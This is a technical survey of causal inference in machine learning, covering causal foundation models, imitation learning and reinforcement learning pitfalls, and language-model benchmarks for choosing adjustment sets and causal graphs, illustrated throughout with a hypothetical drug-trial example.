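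When a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, Do-PFN gave wide ranges that contained the true outcome about as often as they should. In the identifiable cases, its ranges were slightly too wide. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the ranges would be right for a real hidden confounder, such as the immune strength of the hospital's patients, because the hidden confounders in the tests came from much the same simulator as the training data.

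Two further tests used real datasets on smartphone sales and law school admissions. The reference answers came from DoWhy and a widely accepted graph, so agreement with them shows that Do-PFN can reproduce a graph-based estimate, but not that the estimate is right.

### Networks that leave the choice to the user

Two other early models restrict the simulations so that the effect is identifiable. CausalPFN, which has 20 million parameters, is trained only on systems in which the supplied background variables form a valid adjustment set. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalFM, which consists of separate networks for back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instrumental variables.

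In both, a person makes the causal judgement before the network runs. If the hospital gives CausalPFN severity alone, the ideal answer under its assumption is +10. If the hospital also includes fever after treatment, the ideal answer is 0, and if it includes neither, the answer is −14. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to reject any of these choices, because the supplied variables were sufficient in all its training data.

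In return, CausalPFN gains a stronger guarantee. *Causal Foundation Models*, a tutorial on these networks by Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), reports that CausalPFN's developers proved that the mean of the ideal forecast converges to the true value as the number of records grows, if and only if that value is identifiable across the simulated systems. Do-PFN's broader simulations don't meet this condition.

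The tutorial compares all three networks on two datasets that pair records from a job-training study with simulated outcomes. The larger dataset has 16,177 people and the smaller one has 2,675. The table gives the error in the estimated average effect as a share of the true effect.

| Method | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
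| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

CausalPFN was about as accurate as the best conventional methods. It was also much faster, because those methods needed training and tuning on each dataset. Do-PFN and CausalFM recovered only a small part of the effect. Stith and colleagues think these two networks systematically shrink effects towards zero. Do-PFN's broad simulations can't fully explain these poor results, because this version of CausalFM trained only on back-door systems and did worse. Do-PFN had also trained on tables of at most 2,200 rows, fewer than either dataset contains.

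The benchmark's simulated outcomes depend only on the action and the recorded background variables, so adjusting for all the background variables is valid by construction. CausalPFN's success therefore shows that it can adjust well for variables someone else has chosen.

### Whether the networks find the right variables

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) tests the networks in settings that require different strategies. These are the errors under its default conditions:

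| Network | Back-door | Front-door | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubles when its assumption fails, while Do-PFN's stays almost the same. Do-PFN may be adapting to each setting, but its error could also be steady because it always predicts small effects, and the job-training results make this second explanation plausible. In the back-door setting, a recent version of TabPFN combined with a standard adjustment method had a lower error (0.14) than any of the three causal networks.

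*Causal Foundation Models Perform Better without Post-treatment Variables* tests this more directly by including variables that the action affects, such as mediators and colliders, in the queries. Removing them reduced the error by about 25% for Do-PFN and by up to 72% for CausalPFN, without retraining. The researchers knew which variables to remove, and the networks had not learned to ignore them. This is partly a misuse of Do-PFN, since its training queries contained only values from before the action. The test shows that Do-PFN doesn't reliably detect this misuse, but it doesn't show that Do-PFN mishandles mediators in the table of past cases.

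*A Structural View of Query Misspecification in Causal Foundation Models* divides the resulting bias into three parts, which the drug example can illustrate:

- The estimate loses the effect that runs through the mediator. When the drug works only by reducing fever, this is the whole 10 points.
- The estimate is distorted if the drug's remaining effect depends on whether the fever has gone.
- Selecting patients by their fever after treatment makes treated and untreated patients differ in other ways, such as immune strength.

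Irrelevant variables seem to cause less trouble. Do-PFN stayed accurate on simulated graphs with 4 to 10 variables and 2 to 43 arrows. Many of these graphs must have included variables that the estimate didn't need, but the graphs came from the same family as Do-PFN's training data.

Results are less reassuring when the data come from other sources. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, ran simulations based on real-world scenarios in which some comparisons involved very few people, such as a group with 62 people without the exposure and 2 with it. According to Stith and colleagues, CausalPFN's ranges contained the true effect too rarely in this study, although it is unclear whether the researchers had first applied its calibration step.

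*Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) argues that pretraining hides which assumptions a network relies on for a given dataset. Its alternative method tries four representations of the data and uses the one in which similar people have similar outcomes. This method had the best average rank on three standard benchmarks. However, it still assumes that the background variables are sufficient, and similar outcomes are a poor guide to which variables to include. For example, grouping patients by fever after treatment would make outcomes within each group more alike but hide the drug's benefit.

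Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN may first discover the causal structure and then make the appropriate adjustment, but they leave examining the network's internals to future work. Nobody seems to have published such an examination of a network trained to predict the effects of actions. The closest evidence concerns TabPFN, which is trained only on passive prediction. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering of tabular foundation* (2026) reports that, from the fourth layer on, TabPFN's attention from the outcome to each variable reliably indicates whether that variable is a direct cause of the outcome.

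The direct causes of the outcome can include mediators such as fever, so finding those causes is not the same as finding an adjustment set. A signal in the network's attention also doesn't show that the network uses that signal to calculate effects.

### Bias from the simulations

*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem, which can arise even when the background variables are sufficient. The researchers measure confounding as the true average effect minus the raw difference between treated and untreated cases, in standard deviations of the outcome. For the hospital, this is 10 − (−14) = 24 percentage points, or about 0.5 standard deviations.

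Most of the 512 datasets drawn from the simulations behind each of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM had confounding close to zero. In randomly generated systems, the variables that influence the action often don't influence the outcome. Before it sees any new data, a network trained on such systems is therefore strongly biased toward estimates close to the raw difference in outcomes between cases with and without the action.

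A simple example shows how this expectation can affect the estimate. Suppose confounding in the simulations is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the hospital's records suggest confounding of 24 points with a standard error of 5. The two sources then get equal weight, so the combined estimate of confounding is 12 points and the drug's estimated effect is −14 + 12 = −2. With four times as many records, the standard error falls to 2.5, the records get 80% of the weight, and the drug's estimated effect is about +5.

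In this calculation the bias soon fades. Melnychuk and colleagues warn that in flexible models it can fade more slowly than the random error, so the reported range may narrow around the wrong value. The bias doesn't necessarily prevent good estimates in practice, since CausalPFN did well on the heavily confounded job-training data despite the bias from its training simulations.

Their correction compares the forecasts with the recorded outcomes. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the forecasts for a case with and without the action, and let π be the probability that such a case received the action. To the estimated effect, they add the average over all cases of

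A(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − A)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π).

Suppose a network ignored severity and forecast 58% recovery for everyone on the drug and 72% for everyone off it. Its estimated effect would be −14 points. The forecasts with the drug are 32 points too low for mild cases and 8 too high for severe ones. Dividing by π gives the two groups equal weight, so the average correction is (32 − 8)/2 = +12 points. The same calculation for the forecasts without the drug gives (8 − 32)/2 = −12. Adding the difference, 12 − (−12) = 24 points, to the original estimate gives the correct effect of +10.

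Melnychuk and colleagues apply this correction to many plausible versions of the forecasts to adjust the reported uncertainty as well as the estimate. None of the three causal networks outputs both outcome forecasts and treatment probabilities, so the main experiments use TabPFN. The corrected ranges were often better calibrated than those of other Bayesian methods. But with more than about 5,000 records, a measure of the remaining error began to rise again, apparently because TabPFN estimates probabilities near 0 or 1 poorly. The correction also works only if the supplied variables are sufficient.

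### Supplying part of the graph

*Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) lets the user give the network partial knowledge of what causes what. For each pair of variables, the user can state that one causes the other (directly or indirectly), that it does not, or that the answer is unknown. The network then gives more weight to a variable's known causes and less to variables known not to be causes.

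As with the search algorithms, one correct statement about which variable causes the other can be enough to determine the answer. Reuter and colleagues show this with two variables, an action and an outcome that it raises by 0.25. Without the causal direction, the network gives both directions equal weight, so its average forecast is about half the true effect. When the network is given the correct direction, its forecast matches the true effect.

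They also trained three versions of a network on the same simulated systems and compared their errors in estimating the average effect on standard benchmarks. The partial information indicated that the background variables were sufficient, but not how they affect one another.

| Dataset | Passive prediction only | Causal, no graph information | Causal, partial information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant health programme | 81% | 67% | 49% |
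| ACIC competition data | 38% | 46% | 17% |
| Job training, larger | 78% | 99% | 70% |
| Job training, smaller | 103% | 98% | 109% |

The graph information helped on the first three datasets. It also helped on the fourth after the researchers rebalanced the very unequal numbers of treated and untreated people. On two of the four datasets, the network trained only on passive prediction beat the causal network that had no graph information. Passive prediction is enough when the supplied variables are sufficient, but the causal network also gave weight to systems in which they were not.

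On complex simulated data, the gains were statistically clear but small. Reuter and colleagues attribute their small size to the simulator, in which interventions and passive observation usually give similar outcomes. CausalPFN remained the best network overall on the standard benchmarks, but the networks with graph information substantially outperformed it in simulations where the back-door criterion failed.

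Accuracy fell quickly as the researchers reversed more of the stated causal directions, but only gradually as they marked more of them unknown. A user who is unsure of a direction is therefore better off leaving the entry blank than guessing. In these experiments, the researchers assumed there were no hidden variables.

In *PROXIMALFM*, Muller, Kharel and colleagues (2026) train a network to handle hidden confounders by using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the confounder. One kind of proxy may also influence the action, and the other may also influence the outcome. The user has to label each column as the first kind of proxy, the second kind, or an ordinary background variable, because a column's role can't be determined from its values.

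## Agents that learn from recorded behaviour and from acting

Causal foundation models learn from simulated interventions. Many other AI systems learn to act by copying recorded human behaviour, or by trying actions and collecting rewards. They too can confuse what an action causes with what merely accompanies it.

### Copying the wrong cue

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict what a demonstrator will do from what the demonstrator observes. The network then acts by carrying out its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driver whose dashboard has a light that comes on during braking. A driver who is braking now is usually still braking a moment later, so the light predicts the driver's actions well, and the network learns to brake only when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays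 off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't stop for pedestrians. A network that can't see the dashboard learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

The light and the driver's next action are associated because both depend on what the driver was doing a moment earlier. If someone switched the light on or off by hand, the driver would ignore it, and the network must predict this to drive safely.

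A network that predicts a driver's actions better can therefore drive worse. In an experiment that de Haan and his co-authors cite, a network that also received the car's recent path predicted the driver better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although both figures varied widely.

Their remedy is to train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, and then find the right subset to ignore by experiment. With 10 inputs, there are 1,024 subsets. The system either acts while ignoring different subsets and compares the rewards, or asks the expert what to do in situations where the choice of subset most affects its action.

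Larger robot policies still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that some general-purpose policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Researchers have found a separate fix for each version of the problem, but nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another version. Asking an expert during training is a more general fix, but it is expensive. More recordings don't always help, because in some cases copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem.

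Extra information about which parts of a scene matter can help an agent learn. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and fail when someone moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer the network towards the relevant parts of an image.

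### When the demonstrator knows more

An imitator can also lack information that the demonstrator used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers drones that film traffic from above. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which drivers respond to.

In a simplified version, the traffic Z and the tail light L are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. The right action is 1 if Z and L match and 0 otherwise. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. In the recordings, which omit L, the driver seems to choose each action half the time whatever Z is. An imitator that perfectly reproduces these frequencies earns only 0.5 on average.

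Zhang and his co-authors give a complete test for whether imitation can work, based on the causal graph:

1. Delete the arrows that leave the action.
2. Look for a set of variables, all available to the imitator, that blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward.

If such a set exists, the imitator should copy how often the demonstrator takes each action given those variables. Once those variables are known, the demonstrator's action carries no further information about anything else that affects the reward, so drawing actions at random with the same frequencies earns the same average reward. If no such set exists, imitation fails in at least one model with that graph. The tail light fails the test because it affects both the action and the reward.

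The test resembles the back-door criterion, but imitating well is a different problem from identifying an effect. An imitator that passes the test doesn't need a record of the reward. Front-door adjustment can identify the effect of every action even in a graph where no imitator can match an expert who sees the hidden confounder.

A system can fail the test and still succeed in a particular case. Suppose a system copies the doctors in the drug example without seeing severity, so it treats a random half of all patients. Its recovery rate is (70 + 60)/2 = 65%, the same as the doctors', because the drug helps mild and severe cases equally. If the drug helped only severe cases, the system would do worse than the doctors.

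### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A hidden cause creates a further problem when an imitator takes several actions in a row. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item from everything before it. If it takes the actions it predicts, those actions become part of the history it predicts from. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that the model can mistake its own earlier actions for evidence about what an expert knew. They call this self-delusion.

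Suppose a model trained on the hospital's records, with severity left out, decides at random to give a patient the drug. Most treated patients in the records were severe cases, so the model predicts a 58% chance of recovery instead of 70%, as if this patient were probably a severe case too.

The error can grow with each action. In an example from Ortega and his co-authors, an expert plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and chooses it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which is best starts by giving each machine a 20% probability of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses.

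| How the imitator treats its choice | Effect of the choice on the odds | Effect of the loss on the odds | New probability that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | × 6 | × 1/3 | 33% |
| As an intervention | None | × 1/3 | 8% |

The odds compare machine 3 with each of the other machines. An expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 when it is the best as when another machine is, so an imitator that treats its own choice as the expert's becomes more confident in machine 3 even after losing on it. In one simulated run, such an imitator played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times.

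Treating the choice as an intervention removes the factor of 6. If θ is the best machine, a the choice and o the result, the two updates are:

- Evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- Intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The imitator chose without knowing θ, so P(a | θ) describes the expert's behaviour, not the imitator's. The imitator can still learn from the result of its choice. It ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs that used interventions, but settled on a wrong one in two of the three runs without interventions.

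Ordinary training on recordings teaches a model the first update. To teach it the second, Ortega and his co-authors let the model act, ask an expert who knows θ what they would have done next, and train the model to predict the answer. This requires an expert during training. No number of recordings is enough to teach the second update without assumptions about the hidden variable.

The same error can occur in conversation. If a language model invents a menu item and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu, it may keep repeating the item after the customer has corrected it. The effect is small when the user's messages already contain the information the model needs. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions, also discourages such mistakes.

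### Mistaking luck for skill

Some agents learn from recordings that include a score. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward, or return, that followed. To use it, someone specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action that usually preceded one in the recordings.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when chance affects the return. In their example, the recorded players chose each of three actions equally often. One action always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third never earns exactly 1. Among the recordings with a return of 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third the gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

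2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More recordings wouldn't change this. The return is a collider, because both the action and luck affect it. Every gambler with a return of 1 was lucky, and by copying those gamblers the agent in effect holds their luck fixed.

Paster and his co-authors proved that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of what the environment does after each action. Their method, ESPER, looks for outcomes that meet this condition:

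1. Sort the recordings into groups that reveal how the agent behaved but don't help to predict chance events.
2. Calculate the average return in each group.
3. Train the agent to predict actions from this average instead of the return in each recording.

In the example, all gambles can go in one group with an average return of −2.5, so an agent asked for a return of 1 takes the safe action. ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on this task, while a Decision Transformer scored −0.02. Their respective scores were 0.99 and 0.80 at Connect Four, and 0.81 and 0.57 at the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang and Schuurmans, 2022) likewise separates what the policy controls from what it doesn't, and reports large improvements when rewards or events are highly random.

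### Giving credit after the event

An agent that learns by acting also has to separate the effects of its actions from luck. A common method makes an action more likely if the return was higher than a baseline, which is the return the agent expected. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays a football match badly but wins because her teammate Megan, a stranger, turns out to be excellent. If the baseline ignores Megan's skill, the method credits the win to everything Alice did, including her mistakes.

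Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Alice's team wins 90% of games with a strong teammate and 10% with a weak one, and both kinds are equally common. Before the game, the expected return is 0, so her actions get a credit of 1 for a win. Once she knows that Megan is strong, the expected return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the credit for a win is only 0.2. The variance of the credit falls from 1 to 0.36, so she needs fewer games to learn which of her actions help.

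The baseline may use only some later events. Whether Alice's passes reached Megan also helps to explain the win, but it depends on how Alice played. Holding it fixed could remove credit that Alice deserves for her passing, just as holding fever fixed hid the drug's benefit.

Mesnard and his co-authors proved that a summary of later events doesn't bias learning if it is independent of the action, given what the agent knew when it acted. Using such a summary never increases the variance of the credit. A designer can supply the summary, or the agent can learn one that is constrained to contain no information about the action. Other summaries can be used with a correction for how much they reveal about the action, but the correction can increase the variance.

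Independence is enough for unbiased learning, but the action may still have influenced the summary. In one of the two smoking models that no experiment can tell apart, the action changes each person's outcome without changing its probability. Holding such a variable fixed wouldn't bias learning on average, but it could give the wrong answer about what would have happened in a particular game.

### The greedy casino

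An agent's own choice can be useful evidence before the agent acts on it. In an example from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, a casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. A gambler's attraction to one or the other depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. Gamblers don't know this, but the casino does and sets the chances of winning accordingly. The four combinations of these conditions are equally common.

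| Situation | Gambler is drawn to | M1 pays out | M2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15% of the time. An inspector who assigns people to machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Gamblers who always play the machine they are not inclined to play win (50 + 50 + 40 + 40)/4 = 45% of the time.

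A standard learning algorithm compares P(win | do(M1)) with P(win | do(M2)). Both are 30%, so it never does better than chance. Bareinboim and his co-authors instead choose the action a that maximises

E(Y_a | X = x),

where Y_a is the result of playing machine a and x is the machine the agent was about to play.

With two machines, an agent can calculate these values by combining the inspector's results with records of ordinary gamblers. Half of all gamblers are drawn to M1, and they win 15% of the time on it. If q is M1's payout rate for those drawn to M2, then 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × q = 30%, so q = 45%. With more machines, the agent generally has to experiment separately for each inclination.

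In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm won about 150 fewer times than a player who always chose the better machine. The shortfall was 11 when the algorithm took the inclination into account, and about 1 when it also started with the records of ordinary gamblers.

In a second casino, M1 looks better in the records of ordinary gamblers (40% against 15%), but M2 looks better in the randomised test (37.5% against 35%). Gamblers again do best by playing the machine they are not drawn to, which wins 60% of the time for those drawn to M1 and 30% for those drawn to M2.

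The casino example is consistent with the lesson of self-delusion because the two cases differ in what influences the choice. Drink and blinking lights influence the gambler's inclination, so the inclination is evidence about them, whereas nothing hidden influences the imitator's random draw. The gambler should condition on the inclination and treat the final choice as an intervention. The tickle defence of evidential decision theory relies on a signal similar to this inclination.

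In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove that the best policy that uses the inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it. If no hidden variable affects both the inclination and the outcome, the two do equally well. Before recommending a treatment, an AI system that advises doctors could use the same idea by asking which treatment the doctor intends to give.

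### Choosing which variables to set

The gambler sets only one variable. An agent that can set several must also decide which ones to leave alone, and setting more of them can make things worse. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give an example in which U₁ and U₂ are hidden coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and Y is the reward:

- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = X₁ xor U₂
- Y = X₂ xor U₂

When U₂ is 1, it flips X₂ and then flips the result back in Y, so Y always equals X₁ unless someone sets X₂.

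| What the agent sets | Best average reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| X₁ | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Setting X₂ stops it from responding to U₂, so nothing cancels the flip in Y. An agent that always sets every variable it can would miss the best action.

The agent has nine possible actions, counting each value separately and including doing nothing. If it knows the graph but not the equations, it can reduce them to four, because setting both variables has the same effect on the reward as setting X₂ alone, and doing nothing is never better than setting X₁ to its best value. It still has to try setting each variable on its own, because setting X₂ could be the better choice under other equations.

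Park and Lee extend this to agents that know the graph only up to Markov equivalence. Their algorithm keeps the sets of variables that could be best in at least one possible graph.

Park and Lee also consider systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same variable. For example, a lender could give its fraud check an applicant's real postcode and its pricing program a different one. The agent then chooses which inputs to change as well as which variables. They require the designer to state which of these changes are physically possible, since an agent may be able to describe a counterfactual that it cannot produce.

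### What a robust agent must have learned

These methods supply causal knowledge to an agent or make it look for some. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask whether an agent could do well in changing conditions without any. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less the agent earns on average than the best possible policy. Their theorem has four main premises:

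- The agent has low regret after every change in a large set. The set includes setting or shifting any variable in the environment, even a hidden one, and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward. Predicting whether a patient will recover qualifies, but choosing the treatment doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.

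Under these premises, for almost all environments, an observer who knows the reward function can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers everything that affects the reward. When the regret is small, the model's error shrinks in proportion to it, and the model is exact if the agent is optimal.

The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a system earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a patient will recover. A share q of patients come from a ward where everyone gets the drug and 70% recover, and the rest have a complication that rules out recovery. The system should predict recovery when 0.70q is above 0.5, or when q is above 71%. If nobody in the ward gets the drug, 60% recover, and the threshold is 0.5/0.60, or 83%. An observer who sees where the predictions change can calculate both recovery rates, and from them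 the drug's effect.

A system that used the raw 58% and 72% would switch at 86% and 69% instead. If q is 80% in the first case, 56% of patients recover, but the system would predict that they don't, which gives a regret of 0.12.

If the system may have a regret of up to 0.05, the observer can tell only that recovery is between 67% and 74% with the drug and between 57% and 63% without it. With a regret of up to 0.1, the ranges overlap, and these two tests no longer show whether the drug helps.

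*General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that act over many steps and can pursue many different goals. It gives an algorithm that uses an agent's behaviour to recover the probability that each action leads from one state to another. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward doesn't need these probabilities. The paper suggests that adapting to new environments and pursuing new goals require different amounts of causal knowledge.

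Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their premises are demanding. They expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model, and they expect the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but they don't prove either. They tested their procedure on simulated environments with only two hidden variables.

The description "learned a causal model" is also debatable. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. An enormous table listing the right decision for every change would contain that information too, without any internal process that resembles causal reasoning.

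The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. The hospital's records fit both +10 and −14, so training a system only on them doesn't guarantee that it will predict well in both of the wards above.

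## Tests of language models on choosing what to hold fixed

Researchers can also question a language model about causes directly, in words. Their tests cover four tasks:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Choose an adjustment set from a given graph | Here are the arrows between drug, severity, fever and recovery. What should the hospital adjust for? |
| Work out the graph from a description | Here is an account of how the hospital treats infections. Which arrows does it describe? |
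| Supply causal knowledge | Does severity influence who gets the drug, or does the drug cause complications? |
| Answer a counterfactual | This untreated patient did not recover. Would she have recovered on the drug? |

A model can succeed at one task and fail at another. For example, a model that applies the back-door criterion correctly will still estimate the wrong effect if it starts from the wrong graph.

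### Choosing an adjustment set from a graph

Language models choose their words partly at random, so developers often ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, show how this goes wrong when a question has several correct answers. Suppose the drug example also includes age, which affects only recovery. Severity alone is a valid adjustment set, and so is severity with age. A model gives eight answers:

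- Fever, three times
- Severity, twice
- Severity and age, twice
- Nothing, once

Half of the answers are valid, but fever wins the vote. Adjusting for fever alone gives −24 points instead of +10.

Asking the model more times can make the vote less likely to pick a valid set. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are valid but split evenly among four sets, while the other 40% all name the same invalid set. Each valid set gets only 15% of the votes. A theorem by Vaidya and his co-authors implies that the chance of the vote picking a valid set is below 1% with 200 answers. A program that checks each answer needs only one valid answer, and the chance that eight answers include at least one is 1 − 0.4⁸, or more than 99.9%.

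Their method, CALVER, asks the model to set out its reasoning in six parts. A program then checks that:

1. The graph matches the one in the question.
2. The query names the right variables.
3. The proposed set satisfies the graphical criterion.
4. The derivation has the right format.
5. The result survives recalculation.
6. The final answer agrees with the result.

CALVER returns the answer that passes the most checks, or the earliest such answer if there is a tie. It does not use a reference answer. The main test used 126 problems from CLEAR, a benchmark of questions about causal graphs. Each problem had several valid answers; some asked for adjustment sets and others for related objects, such as a set that makes two variables independent. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem eight times per run.

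| Way of choosing among the eight answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first | 24.8% |
| Ask another language model to judge | 27.4% |
| Use the model's own confidence | 30.1% |
| Use a trained reward model | 30.5% |
| Vote | 30.9% |
| CALVER | 42.1% |
| Always find a valid answer if there is one | 51.8% |

CALVER and the grader apply the same rule on this test, so the gain comes from having the rule rather than from better reasoning by the model. CALVER also raised accuracy from 27% to 47% for Mistral NeMo 12B and from 49% to 62% for Qwen2.5-32B. All these models date from 2024, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

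A graph algorithm solves this task exactly, so a language model isn't necessary. For example, a program can find the action's direct causes in the graph and adjust for them, if they have all been recorded.

Vaidya and colleagues report that the grader released with GeneralCI, a 2025 benchmark, doesn't enforce the rule against adjusting for descendants of the action. A grader that checks only for open back-door paths would accept adjusting for both severity and fever in the drug example, although doing so gives an effect of 0.

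Success on this task shows that a model can apply a criterion when a question calls for it. The same model could still compare raw recovery rates when recommending a treatment if the prompt includes no graph and doesn't mention adjustment.

### Working out the graph from a description

Vaidya and his co-authors also rewrote published causal graphs as text. Qwen2.5-7B recovered the exact graph 83% of the time from text that stated each arrow, 37% from descriptions of mechanisms, and 34% from ordinary narratives with distracting details. Mistral NeMo 12B recovered it 67% of the time from the descriptions of mechanisms and 64% from the narratives.

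A model doesn't always need the exact graph, but a nearly exact one may not be enough. Suppose the drug example is part of a larger graph with 23 arrows, and a model finds all of them except severity → recovery. Its F1 score for arrows is 0.98, but its graph has no back-door path, so the model would adjust for nothing and report −14. If it had missed an unrelated arrow instead, the F1 score would be the same and the answer would still be +10.

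Extracting one graph and letting a program find the adjustment set works best when the text is clear. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, this method gave a valid set 93% of the time when the text stated the arrows and 97% when it described mechanisms. CALVER, which checked each answer against the graph the model had drawn for that answer, reached 84% and 82%. The two methods did about equally well on narratives. Agreement between readings is a poor guide to which method to use, because the model often misread a narrative in the same way each time.

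*CausalDS* (2026) tests newer models as data-science agents. In one example, a subsidy leads to treatment only if the subsidy is large enough and the soil is permeable. All six agents reconstructed the same graph and recognised that no recorded variables could block the back-door paths. They disagreed about whether the subsidy, an instrument, could still identify the average effect for the whole population. The agents using GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly concluded that it could not. The one using Claude Opus 4.8 suggested that it might if effects were linear and additive, but the threshold in the example rules that out. The subsidy can't change treatment where the soil isn't permeable, so it gives no information about the effect there. The example shows that an agent can draw the right graph and still add an assumption that the description doesn't support, though one example isn't enough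 to rank the models.

Success on this task doesn't show that an agent would notice severity in a patient's full medical record. The writer of a description has already selected most of the relevant variables, while an agent at work has to select them itself from everything it observes.

### Supplying causal knowledge

Like a human expert, a language model may be able to give the correct direction of an arrow in a causal graph when data can't determine it. But a high score on a published graph may only show that the model has memorized that graph.

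Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested models such as GPT-4 on standard causal graphs. Given only the names of the graphs "Cancer" and "Earthquake", a model listed all their variables and arrows. It could not have worked out from general knowledge about earthquakes which variables the graph's designers had chosen.

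One study tested language models on four causal graphs from papers published after the models' training data ended. It used LLM-BFS, a method that starts with the variables that nothing else causes and works outwards, asking a language model what each variable directly causes. LLM-BFS had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia, a standard benchmark graph, but only 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Combining the model's arrows with the PC search algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

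Memory may not explain the whole gap. Five experts disagreed considerably about the Alzheimer's graph, and the final version kept the arrows that at least two of them supported. The scores also come from models that newer ones have replaced. But the case for new benchmarks applies to every generation of models, because each model's training data may include the graphs used to test earlier ones.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, use a language model only where statistical algorithms disagree:

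1. Three search algorithms each propose a graph, and the system accepts whatever all three agree on.
2. The language model answers questions about up to 30 of the agreed pairs of variables, which gives an estimate of its accuracy.
3. For each disputed pair, the system combines the algorithms' votes with the model's answer, unless that answer couldn't change the result.
4. The system removes any loops.

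If m is the model's estimated accuracy and s is that of the algorithms, the model's answer gets the weight

(m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (s − 0.5)³].

With accuracies of 80% and 70%, the model's weight is 0.027/0.035, or 77%. This assumes the model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on agreed pairs, though the agreed pairs may be easier.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table counts the arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to correct each graph. GES is one of the three search algorithms.

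| Network | True arrows | LLM-BFS | GES | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 52 | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Alarm | 46 | 44 | 8 | 5 |
| Barley | 84 | 121 | 54 | 43 |
| Win95pts | 112 | 147 | 40 | 28 |

On the two largest networks, LLM-BFS produced graphs with more errors than a graph with no arrows, which would have one error for each true arrow.

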